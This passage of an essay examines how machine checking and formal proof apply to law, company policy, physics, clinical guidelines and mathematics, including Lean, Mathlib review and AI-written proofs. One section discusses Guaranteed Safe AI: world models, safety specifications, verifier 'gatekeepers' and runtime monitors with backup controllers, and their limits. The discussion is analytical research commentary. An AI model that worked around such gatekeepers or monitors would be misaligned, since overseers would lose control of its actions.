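These checks do not settle what the law's vaguer terms mean. The Section 121 program takes as input the dates when the home was the seller's principal residence, so someone who splits the year between two homes has to decide which one qualifies before running it. Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, points out that in court each side can argue for its own reading of such a term, while a program builds in one reading, usually the agency's. Programmers can let users choose between readings, but this is expensive and nobody can foresee every reading.

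Some wrong results take much longer to discover than others. The French military's pay system, which had to handle 174 kinds of bonus and supplement, once produced a paycheck of 3 cents, an error any family would notice immediately. Other families learned years later that they owed the state enormous sums.

### Company policy

Companies have an easier job than legislatures because a company can rewrite its own policy if it finds the policy ambiguous. Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's policy. The customer uploads a policy document, and language models turn it into variables and logical rules, which the customer can inspect and edit. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables. A solver then checks whether the rules support the answer.

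Suppose the policy is "Full-time employees with at least 12 months' service may take parental leave." A direct translation is

`full_time and months >= 12 => may_take_leave`

| Employee's question mentions | Chatbot's answer | What the solver finds |
|---|---|---|
| full-time, 14 months | yes | follows from the rule |
| full-time, 14 months | no | contradicts the rule |
| 14 months, but not their hours | yes | neither |
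| part-time, 14 months | no | neither |

The last row will surprise many customers because the rule specifies who qualifies but doesn't exclude anyone else. Most readers would take the policy to exclude part-time staff, so the customer has to notice the difference and change "if" to "if and only if".

Amazon made the service generally available in August 2025 and advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", which is the company's own figure for the best case. The solver should almost never make a mistake, so most errors will come from translating the policy and then each conversation. A useful independent test would use policies that Amazon hadn't chosen and have people judge the answers. It would also keep separate counts of wrong answers that passed and right answers that didn't, because a service can easily avoid passing wrong answers by passing almost nothing.

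Published work on similar systems measures other things, such as how much of a policy the rules cover. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use a language model to translate instructions and policy documents into Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, and then have a model criticise the result. On a benchmark for AI agents in medicine, their rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules did. Coverage is useful, but it doesn't show that the rules are correct, because a rule can cover a sentence of the policy and still misstate it.

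*interwhen* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns each policy rule into a Lean specification, writes a program to check compliance, and proves that the program meets the specification. The proof protects against programming errors, but it doesn't show that the specification matches the original English rule, and the same model wrote both the specification and the program.

Even an imperfect check could be useful. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, but the airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. A solver with a correct version of the policy would have flagged the chatbot's answer before he bought his ticket.

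### Physics and chemistry in Lean

Scientists can write down a derivation as precisely as mathematicians can. In *Formalizing Chemical Physics Using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2024), Bobbin and colleagues did this for parts of chemistry, including the Langmuir model, which predicts how much of a surface gas molecules will cover.

Let θ be the covered fraction of the surface and p the pressure of the gas. The model assumes that molecules land at a rate proportional to the pressure and to the free space, kp(1 − θ), and leave at a rate proportional to the covered space, dθ. When the two rates balance,

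kp(1 − θ) = dθ

and solving for θ gives

θ = Kp / (1 + Kp), where K = k/d

Lean can confirm that the second equation follows from the first if the author rules out division by zero. A later theory, BET, allows molecules to pile up in layers and uses an infinite sum, 1 + x + x² + …, which is finite only when x is between −1 and 1. Textbook derivations can easily leave out conditions like these. Bobbin and colleagues report that using Lean led them to add mathematical conditions that the original papers hadn't stated.

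The proof doesn't show that any real surface behaves this way. The model assumes that every spot on the surface is equally attractive and that neighbouring molecules don't interact. On a rough surface the formula can be badly wrong even though the proof is valid. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) makes the same distinction. Lean checks the reasoning, but it takes scientific judgement and evidence to decide whether the assumptions are appropriate and whether the model matches observations.

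Larger libraries are under way. *HepLean* (Tooby-Smith, 2024) introduced a project to put results from high-energy physics into Lean. The project later grew into PhysLean, which now covers other areas of physics too. *Lean4Physics* (2025) starts from units of measurement, because physics rests on rules found by experiment and has few pure definitions to build on. Checking units is a good first step because it catches mistakes, such as adding a length to a time, without requiring anyone to know whether the theory is true.

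AI translations of physics can be unfaithful in ways that only a physicist would notice. *FormalScience* (2026) gives an example from quantum mechanics, the expression ½(q − ip)(q + ip), where q and p stand for position and momentum. These are operators, and the order of multiplication matters: in suitable units, qp − pq = i. Multiplying out therefore gives

½(q − ip)(q + ip) = ½(q² + p² − 1)

The AI-written version declared q and p to be complex numbers, whose order doesn't matter in multiplication, so the −1 disappears. That −1 corresponds to the energy that a quantum oscillator has even in its lowest state. Lean cannot check whether the symbol p represents a momentum, as intended. In another example, about how quantum systems change over time, the AI system assumed without proof the properties of the exponential function that the argument depends on.

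### Clinical guidelines

Medical guidelines seem suited to machine checking because doctors have already written them as rules, but vague wording can make some rules hard to encode. *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* describes an attempt to encode the reasons for withholding clot-dissolving drugs from stroke patients. The program gave correct results for all 49 invented patients, but the researchers had left out five rules. Some used words like "unclear" and "major". One referred to two attempts at treating blood pressure without giving the time between them, and another to a "recent severe haemorrhage" without saying how recent.

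A later study, *Applying openEHR's Guideline Definition Language to the SITS international stroke treatment registry*, ran such checks on thousands of real cases. The researchers had to write extra rules for values missing from the records. For example, the guideline doesn't specify whether a case passes, fails or counts as unknown if nobody recorded the patient's blood pressure, so someone has to decide.

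Writing clinical guidelines in a formal language also exposes faults in them. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a research review, lists contradictory recommendations, overlapping drug schedules and paths that lead to no recommendation, many of which human reviewers had missed. In one study, traditional guidelines explicitly covered only 12.6% of theoretically possible patients. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because many of the possible combinations of symptoms and test results hardly ever occur.

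Language models can now do some of the translation. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* used them to translate guidelines from NICE, which advises the English health service. The models did noticeably worse on one guideline than on another, perhaps because of how it was written. The paper suggests treating rules that a model omits or garbles as a sign that the original recommendation may be vague. This seems sensible because a doctor then looks at the original English, and nobody has to trust the translation.

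It is harder to establish which rules are authoritative in medicine than in tax. *Improving the Quality and Utility of Electronic Health Record Data through Ontologies* reports that a US database listed 486 guidelines for high blood pressure alone in November 2015. A program can follow one of them perfectly and break another. *Prototype Development of an Expert System of Computerized Clinical Guidelines for COVID-19* describes a Saudi system whose developers had three experts review the rules, an odd number so that a majority vote could settle any disagreement. A vote decides which rule goes into the program, but the majority can still be wrong about what helps patients.

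Wrong passes are also hard to detect. A stroke patient who bleeds after treatment might have bled anyway, so one bad outcome rarely proves that the rule was wrong.

### Simulation and experiment

Doctors generally give clot-dissolving drugs within 4.5 hours of a stroke's first symptoms. A machine can check hospital records against that limit, but the limit itself comes from clinical trials, which logic could not replace.

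Trials and other experiments give evidence about the world, which a proof can't do, but they cover only a sample. If 300 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the 3/n rule puts the true rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence, for patients like those in the trial. This result doesn't rule out the side effect, and the limit may not hold for older patients or those who also take other drugs.

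A simulation is weaker than a proof because it checks only the cases that are run, and weaker than an experiment because it relies on a model of the world. For example, a drone's software might survive 10,000 simulated gusts of wind, while a proof could cover every gust that the simulator's model of air allows. But both rely on that model, and both will be wrong if real air behaves differently near tall buildings. Finding out whether it does requires flying the drone.

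### Proofs about physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer applied this reasoning to computers themselves in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof about a program starts from rules about what each instruction does, such as "ADD stores the sum of two numbers". These rules are true by definition for an abstract machine. Whether a physical processor stores the right sum depends on its design, temperature and power supply, and people can find out only by observation. So a proof can establish what a program does on the abstract machine, but the claim that a particular computer will behave the same way is a prediction that can turn out false.

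De Millo and colleagues attacked verification because nobody reads or discusses machine proofs. Fetzer thought this was the wrong reason. He argued that even a proof that every mathematician had read and admired would not guarantee how the physical machine behaves.

Several computer scientists replied angrily that nobody in the field had claimed otherwise. They had a point, and careful projects such as seL4 now publish their assumptions about hardware. But buyers who see the word "verified" may well think the proof covers the hardware too.

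In 1994, users discovered that the Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong because some entries were missing from a table on the chip. Even a program that had been proved correct would have given wrong answers when it relied on those divisions. Chip makers responded by formally verifying their own designs. A proof can now include the design of the divider, but it still doesn't cover a chip with a manufacturing fault.

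Such proofs are still useful despite Fetzer's argument. Engineers have far more evidence that processors add correctly than that any new program is free of bugs, so a proof that assumes the processor adds correctly removes most of the doubt about the program. A proof removes much less doubt about predictions of how the weather, a crowd or a human body will behave.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to apply this kind of proof to the behaviour of AI systems in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out an approach with three parts. The world model, which earlier sections called an environment model, describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

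Suppose an AI system operates the gates of a dam. The world model describes how rain, the river and the gates change the water level. The specification might require that the chance of water spilling over the top in the next year be below one in a million. The verifier checks a proof that the AI system's plan meets this specification. An operator who couldn't judge the plan could still rely on it if the world model and the specification are right.

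The most common objection to using machine checks outside mathematics and code is that the world is too hard to model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that the dangers people worry about most involve biology and human society, which nobody can model precisely enough to prove much about. A dam is a fairly simple system, but an AI system that gives medical or political advice affects the world through what people do with the advice, and there is no good model of that. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a broad agreement on research topics, includes world models but says they remain challenging to construct.

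Supporters reply that the world model doesn't have to be complete. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the right level of detail depends on the specification, and that a model can be deliberately pessimistic. The dam's engineers can assume that the river might carry anything up to twice the largest flow on record, rather than predict its flow, and the proof then covers every flow in that range. This works for dams, although it means keeping the water lower than necessary in most years. It is less helpful where a pessimistic model allows almost anything to happen, because no useful plan would then pass the check.

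Another response is to learn the model from data and measure its error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research that has done this. But people can measure the error only in conditions they have observed or simulated, which may not include the largest flood in two centuries.

In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes monitoring as a further layer of protection. While the system runs, software compares new observations with the model, and a simpler backup controller can take over if the two don't match. A dam's operators would probably have hours to react, but someone who relied on the same method for a system that designs viruses might have no warning.

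The other main objection is that harm is hard to specify. The dam's AI system could keep the water below the top by opening every gate and flooding a village downstream. The engineers can add limits to protect the village, the farmers who need water in August, and the fish. But for each limit, somebody has to know about the danger beforehand and decide how much of it is acceptable. Ammann gives the example of a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, but this leaves "harm" undefined.

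Supporters answer that a specification for one job doesn't have to define harm in general. Engineers already write safety limits for dams, trains and aircraft. This argument is persuasive for systems that have a narrow purpose and whose failures engineers know from long experience. It doesn't help much with a general-purpose AI system, which people can ask to do almost anything. It also doesn't settle who sets the limits. Ammann treats this as an open problem and wants research on how the people affected could deliberate about acceptable risks.

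The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's first author, designed it. The original plan was to show that AI systems could control things like power grids under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its plans.

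The programme has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped a competition to fund specialised AI models shortly before applications closed because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the same abilities. The £18 million for that work went to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved the programme's main focus to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Existing projects, including one on the supply of medicines, continue to their scheduled end.

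Ammann took over as director, and in her May 2026 plan she says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. A funding call that closed in July was for teams to verify security-critical software and teams to attack it. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

ARIA says it changed focus because of the speed of AI progress, and it hasn't said that modelling the physical world proved too hard. But the four questions have much better answers in the new field. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall, a program that controls which messages may enter a network. Engineers can specify a firewall fairly precisely and model its inputs as data, and he noted that feedback comes much faster in information technology. Physical systems remain a longer-term aim. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the proving, trust will depend increasingly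 on the specifications and assumptions.

### Judgements that nobody has specified

A physicist who has worked out how to steer a rocket can usually write the method as a program, but can't write down how they recognise their own mother, an example from *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Nobody has a definition of her face that a verifier could use. But the physicist can label photographs with near certainty, so a test suite can measure how often a program recognises her correctly. Radiologists looking for tumours are in a similar position, because a biopsy can later confirm or correct their readings.

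Some judgements have no reliable answers to test against. A judge who believes a witness rarely learns whether the witness was lying. An editor who turns down a novel may see another publisher succeed with it, but sales don't show whether the novel was any good.

Lawmakers also leave some terms vague on purpose, as Merigoux points out. Drivers, for example, must take "reasonable care", and courts decide what that means on an icy road or outside a school. If a legislature replaced the phrase with a table of speeds and distances, a machine could check every driver against the table, but the check might fail a careful driver or pass a careless one.

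University admissions combine a checkable rule with a judgement that nobody has written down. French law requires each university to admit at least a certain percentage of students with state scholarships, and a program can confirm that a university has done so, but not that it chose the applicants who will make the best doctors. In custody cases, the judge must decide what is in a child's best interests, and nobody ever finds out how the child would have done with the other parent.

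## What experts still do once a checker is in place

A mathematician can usually state exactly what they are trying to prove, which a judge in a custody case can't do. If a checker can leave experts with little to do in any field, it should be mathematics. Mathematicians have used Lean to prove and accept results they couldn't have handled alone. But a good deal of work remained, some of which few people can do.

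### Results beyond the people who proved them

Paul Erdős offered $1,000 to anyone who could settle his conjecture that every finite Sidon set can be extended to a perfect difference set. A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no difference between two members occurs twice. A set is a perfect difference set if, for some number v, dividing the differences between its members by v leaves every remainder except 0 exactly once. For example, {1, 2, 4} is a perfect difference set with v = 7, because its differences leave each remainder from 1 to 6 once.

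Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, showed that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} can't be extended in this way. While preparing the paper, they found by accident that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample in 1947, almost thirty years before Erdős first posed the question. Nobody seemed to have noticed Hall's counterexample, so they wondered whether his proof had a flaw. They wanted a machine check but weren't experts in Lean, so they had ChatGPT write the code, which ran to more than 6,000 lines. This took about a week of full-time work with overtime, spread over a month. Getting ChatGPT to prove that a collection of pairs has an even number of members in total took several days and 250 lines.

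Alexeev and Mixon checked the formal statement themselves. Formal Conjectures already had a Lean version of the problem, but it accidentally allowed v = 0. In Lean, working with remainders modulo 0 means working with ordinary integers, where a perfect difference set can be infinite. A fairly easy argument shows that any finite Sidon set can be extended to an infinite perfect difference set, so the Lean conjecture was true even though the intended one was false. An AI prover that started from the faulty version could have produced a valid proof that gave the wrong answer to Erdős's question. Alexeev and Mixon ruled out v = 0 and tested their definitions by proving some simple facts, such as that every perfect difference set is a Sidon set.

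The checker let the researchers work without a Lean expert, but they still needed their own knowledge of mathematics. They had found their counterexample before ChatGPT wrote any Lean, and they knew enough to notice that v = 0 was a different problem.

Volunteers on large Lean projects have also worked on proofs they didn't fully understand. Peter Scholze still had doubts about his own theorem when he proposed the Liquid Tensor Experiment. According to slides from a talk on Lean, the team checked and simplified his proof "without fully understanding" it. This is possible because Lean lets a project leader state an intermediate result with "sorry" in place of its proof. Others can use the result immediately, while a volunteer who knows only that part of the subject works on the proof. The volunteer has to understand the statement and its definitions, and Lean checks that the results fit together.

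Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is a more extreme case, since he admitted that he hadn't mastered much of the mathematics around it. According to Mint, he wrote in his note that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Lean gave other mathematicians a reason to believe the proof even though Alpöge couldn't explain all of it.

A checker can also save an expert from reading a proof. Buzzard describes receiving a 12-page AI-written counterexample in July 2026 in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on his Xena Project blog. The counterexample concerned group schemes, a geometric generalisation of groups. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining any element with itself four times gives the identity. Alexander Grothendieck had asked about 60 years earlier whether group schemes follow the same pattern, and Buzzard had once spent a week on the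 problem.

Buzzard refused to read the 12 pages and asked for a Lean proof. Four hours later he had one, 1,076 lines long. In under five minutes, he scanned it for code that might damage his computer, compiled it, read the statement and was satisfied that the counterexample was right. The statement used only concepts from Mathlib, so he could trust that its terms had their usual meanings. Someone who had never heard of group schemes could have compiled the file just as quickly but wouldn't have known whether it answered Grothendieck's question.

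### Reviewing for Mathlib

Buzzard could rely on Mathlib's definitions because other people had already vetted them. *Growing Mathlib* (2025), a paper on how volunteers maintain the library, explains that every contribution needs human approval even though Lean checks every proof. Automatic tests reject missing proofs and extra axioms, so reviewers spend their time checking whether definitions are well designed, the documentation makes sense and the new material is in the right place.

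An expert still has to choose between definitions that Lean would accept. For example, n can be defined as even if n = k + k for some k, or if dividing it by 2 leaves no remainder. The definitions agree for whole numbers, but the first makes sense wherever things can be added, while the second needs division with remainders. If a library adopted the second, its theorems about even numbers would apply in fewer places, and somebody would eventually have to rewrite them.

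Poor design can also make a library slow to check. Mathlib's proofs were correct, but its classes of functions were once organised in a way that made Lean run long, pointless searches. Anne Baanen rearranged them and cut the number of instructions needed to build the library by 19%.

Anyone can comment on a contribution to mathlib. A group of experienced reviewers can recommend it, and a maintainer makes the final decision. In the seminar talk *Growing mathlib*, Rothgang counted 53 reviewers, 26 of them maintainers, for 650 contributors. By the time of the 2025 paper, mathlib had about 30 maintainers, most of whom also had teaching, supervision or administrative duties. As a group, they need to cover different specialities, because someone who can judge a definition in probability may not be able to judge one in algebraic geometry.

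*Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (2020) already warned that Mathlib's growth threatened to overwhelm its maintainers, and described automatic checks that could take over some of the routine work. But the backlog has kept growing, from about 1,500 open contributions in 2025. The Next Web reports that by September 2026 there were around 3,000, with more than 600 of them active in the review queue.

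AI systems are adding to the review queue, but Buzzard, a maintainer, says Mathlib doesn't currently accept AI reviews. Reviewers are also reluctant to look at AI-written contributions because most are poor. *MathlibPR*, a benchmark built from past contributions, tests whether language models could help with reviewing.

Another idea is to put AI-written material in a separate library. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, discusses one such proposal, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin's "merely true". A separate library would reduce the load on reviewers, and it seems a sensible place for theorems stated entirely in Mathlib's terms. New definitions would be a problem, since people trust Mathlib's definitions largely because of the review that such a library is meant to avoid.

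### What the Fermat proof contributed

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a good test of how much human work remains, because people contributed so little to it. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote its 13 million lines over 11 days in August 2026. The agents proved 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses about 29,500 of them. People wrote the one-line goal and occasionally suggested priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon."

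Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which others, and the agents used this map to choose what to prove next. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, and they caught several false ones. No expert had to vet the intermediate statements. A false one would have wasted the agents' time, but it couldn't have damaged the result, because the kernel checks every proof leading to the final theorem.

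The agents also built on decades of human work. They followed three mathematicians' 1995 account of Wiles's argument, used Mathlib throughout, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other.

Buzzard had a £1 million grant to spend five years formalising the same theorem. The Next Web estimates that Claude's output cost about $300,000, using the list price of a similar model. That estimate leaves out the failed attempts and everything the agents read, so the comparison with the grant is very rough.

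Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was right, and he wrote that, as mathematics, the formalisation "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing". He was far more impressed by what it showed about automatic formalisation. He told Anthropic that the technique could find errors in published mathematics, reduce referees' work and make it possible to check AI-written proofs rigorously.

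He also still has work to do. In an explanation quoted in a Hacker News thread started by jlebar (2026), he says his grant requires him to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write an interactive document that lets people explore the modern proof. He guessed that Anthropic wouldn't write the document, and its agents had followed an older route anyway.

Anthropic acknowledges that the proof's 13 million lines aren't in a form Mathlib would accept. The proof also establishes the deepest results it relies on, including theorems of Mazur and Ribet, only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. That is enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but a researcher who wanted the general version of Ribet's theorem would have to formalise the rest.

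### Explaining the Riemann proof

Mathematicians began explaining the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis the day after a machine checked it, whereas they had understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem long before a machine checked it. Rubinstein posted a 164-page draft guide on 21 November 2026 and a 265-page version the next day, both written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems.

The guide is meant to present the argument in the style of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann Hypothesis from two estimates and a main inequality, which is an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It proves the estimates with the help of published theorems, but it only reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. It lists what remains to be written up and works through only the simplest case in full.

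A reader in late November could be confident that the theorem was true and still be unable to follow a complete argument for it on paper. Lean doesn't check the guide's prose, so if the guide departs from the Lean proof, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did, a mathematician will have to notice.

Other people worked on making the Lean proof easier to study. Sernau posted a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines, four times as long as his compact rewrite, though the shorter version is better for a checker. Bartosz Naskręcki put up a site that records who has checked what and includes a guide to how the proof proceeds.

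The Clay Institute's rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance, so nobody can collect the prize before late 2028. The wait makes most sense as time for someone to find a mistake, and a mistake is very unlikely after the Lean checks. But the rules leave mathematicians to decide whether they can accept a proof that they trust but don't yet understand, and they may well disagree with each other.

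### The withheld Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI took almost the opposite approach with another of the Clay problems. On 26 October 2026 it announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, "exists", meaning it has a sound mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times reports that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a "shepherding committee" of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

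Nobody outside could check anything in the meantime. Alpöge's proof passed its machine checks within about a day. Five people reading 1,147 pages will need far longer and may still have doubts, as the Kepler referees did.

Holding a proof back has some merit, because a wrong proof of a famous problem can waste a lot of other people's time. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the manuscripts it published in early October. But at a Royal Society meeting three days after the announcement, mathematicians complained that this kind of secrecy makes needless errors more likely. Buzzard told the meeting that the AI labs were doing only one part of the job.

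Even with a Lean proof, physicists would still be needed, because someone would have to define formally what it means for the theory to exist. The full Clay problem also requires a proof of a "mass gap", which roughly means that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. The announcement, as reported, is about existence, so an expert would want to know whether the proof also covers the mass gap before calling the problem solved.

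### Understanding a result and judging its importance

People can be certain that a result is true without knowing why. A standard Sudoku puzzle needs at least 17 clues to have only one solution. Mathematicians know this because a computer searched through the possible 16-clue puzzles and found none with a single solution. Hardly anyone doubts the result, but the search doesn't explain why the minimum is 17.

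For many mathematicians, finding the right question is harder than answering it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem that he knew was true as soon as he thought of it. Proving it would have been straightforward, but he balked at writing out hundreds of pages of details. The hard part had been sensing that a theorem of roughly that kind should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. An AI system with a checker could now write and check those pages. It might also suggest definitions, but the checker wouldn't show which ones were worth having.

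A correct result can also go unnoticed. Hall's 1947 counterexample to Erdős's conjecture appeared in a famous journal, but nobody had connected it with the conjecture. A standard book on unsolved problems cites Hall's paper two sentences before presenting the conjecture as open. Alexeev and Mixon found that language models couldn't locate the counterexample either, even after being told it existed. If AI systems produce thousands of correct theorems, people may overlook many more answers in this way.

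Lean also cannot settle arguments about whether a theorem matters. When Buzzard told people at Imperial about the group-scheme counterexample, a colleague replied that the question wasn't very interesting, because such an easy answer showed that nobody had thought about it for long. Buzzard thought his colleague was in denial.

### Whether a machine check can justify a theorem

Some philosophers think a machine check is the wrong kind of evidence for a mathematical claim, however reliable it is. The argument goes back to the four-colour theorem, which Appel and Haken proved in 1977 with a computer that worked through more than a thousand cases. Two years later Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had seen a proof of it. He argued that people who believe the theorem are trusting a computer experiment, and that a proof isn't supposed to rest on experiments.

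Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, extend this worry to AI systems. They start by observing that reliability isn't enough to make something a proof. Some tests can tell whether a huge number is prime with a smaller chance of error than many published proofs have, yet mathematicians don't count passing such a test as a proof.

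Some argue that reliability is all an AI system can offer, because a language model learns from a finite number of examples. Suppose every addition it has seen had a total below some enormous number. It may have learned a rule that matches addition for totals below that number and gives 5 for all others. More testing can't rule this out, because there will always be larger numbers that nobody has tried. The same could be true of any concept the model uses, so its past success gives only probable grounds for trusting its next proof.

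Tanswell and Berg don't think checking solves the problem with AI-written proofs. They point out that these proofs are fluent even when they are wrong, which makes their errors harder for human checkers to spot than errors in a person's proof. They also deny that computer verification can turn an AI-written proof into a proper mathematical justification.

Detlefsen and Luker answered the older argument in 1980 by pointing out that traditional proofs also depend on an empirical assumption, namely that people did the calculations correctly. Buzzard gives a more practical reply, that "you can choose your level of paranoia". Anyone who distrusts one computer can repeat the run on another, and anyone who distrusts the program can ask for a formal proof, like the one Georges Gonthier provided for the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians also accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose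 proof is thousands of pages long, too much for any one person to check.

The argument about learned concepts has much less force against a kernel, because people wrote the kernel's rules instead of training it on examples. If a model has learned a strange concept of addition and uses it in a proof, the kernel will reject that step. The argument does apply when the model writes the formal statement, because the strange concept could end up in the theorem itself, and this is a good philosophical reason for a person to read the statement.

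Tanswell and Berg accept that someone could be almost completely certain of a result from an AI system. That is enough for a person who only needs to know whether to rely on a theorem. Their objection matters more to mathematicians who want a proof to show why the theorem is true.

### Training people to check statements

Most people who can check a formal statement learned to read Lean by writing proofs in it, and AI systems now do much of that writing. Computational Complexity remarks that people no longer need to write Lean themselves, any more than they need to write Python. If fewer people learn this way, there may eventually be too few who can judge what the AI systems have proved.

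The evidence on what experts still do once a checker is in place is thin and mostly comes from Buzzard. In his early slides, *The future of mathematics*, he describes the Lean club for undergraduates that he started in 2017. Most of the first group soon left, partly because nobody knew what they were doing. The two who stayed, Chris Hughes and Kenny Lau, learned by putting their own coursework into Lean, and he says both became better at it than he was. An AI system could do those exercises quickly today.

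AI models could also overtake students on more advanced training projects. One of Buzzard's doctoral students, Edison Xie, has been formalising part of class field theory, a demanding area of number theory. In 2025, formalising a harder part of the same theory in Lean seemed like a fantasy to Buzzard. In June 2026 Alexeev, by then at OpenAI, announced that a new model had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, including some of the harder theorems. Xie will presumably still learn a great deal from his project, but a supervisor may find it harder to give the next student a similar topic when a model might finish it before the student has properly started.

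Experts also teach by reviewing. "Growing Mathlib" describes how newcomers learn good design from experienced users' comments on their work, and how regular review meetings train new reviewers. A newcomer who submits AI-written code will probably learn less from the comments, and maintainers with 3,000 open contributions have less time to write them.

Alexeev and Mixon read and corrected a Lean statement even though they couldn't write the proof. This suggests that people can learn to read Lean without learning to write proofs in it, at least if they already know the mathematics. AI help may also bring in people who would never have tried Lean on their own. The number of Mathlib contributors rose from 650 in Rothgang's talk to more than 750 in the Lean slides from June 2026. But that number counts everyone who has ever contributed, so it can't fall and is a poor measure of how many people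 are learning now.

A few people's experiences can't show whether the number of trained people is rising or falling, so the idea that automation will cause a shortage of people who can check statements is still only an argument. These experiences all concern mathematics, which makes them even weaker evidence about the supply of engineers who can specify software.

There is better evidence that people who are expert in both advanced mathematics and proof assistants are already scarce. *Accelerating mathematics*, a post on Buzzard's blog, uses the example of the Langlands programme, a large web of conjectures in number theory. Anyone putting more of its definitions into a proof assistant would have to be an expert in both. Buzzard has tried to train doctoral students and postdocs to do this work, but he complains that tech companies keep hiring them.
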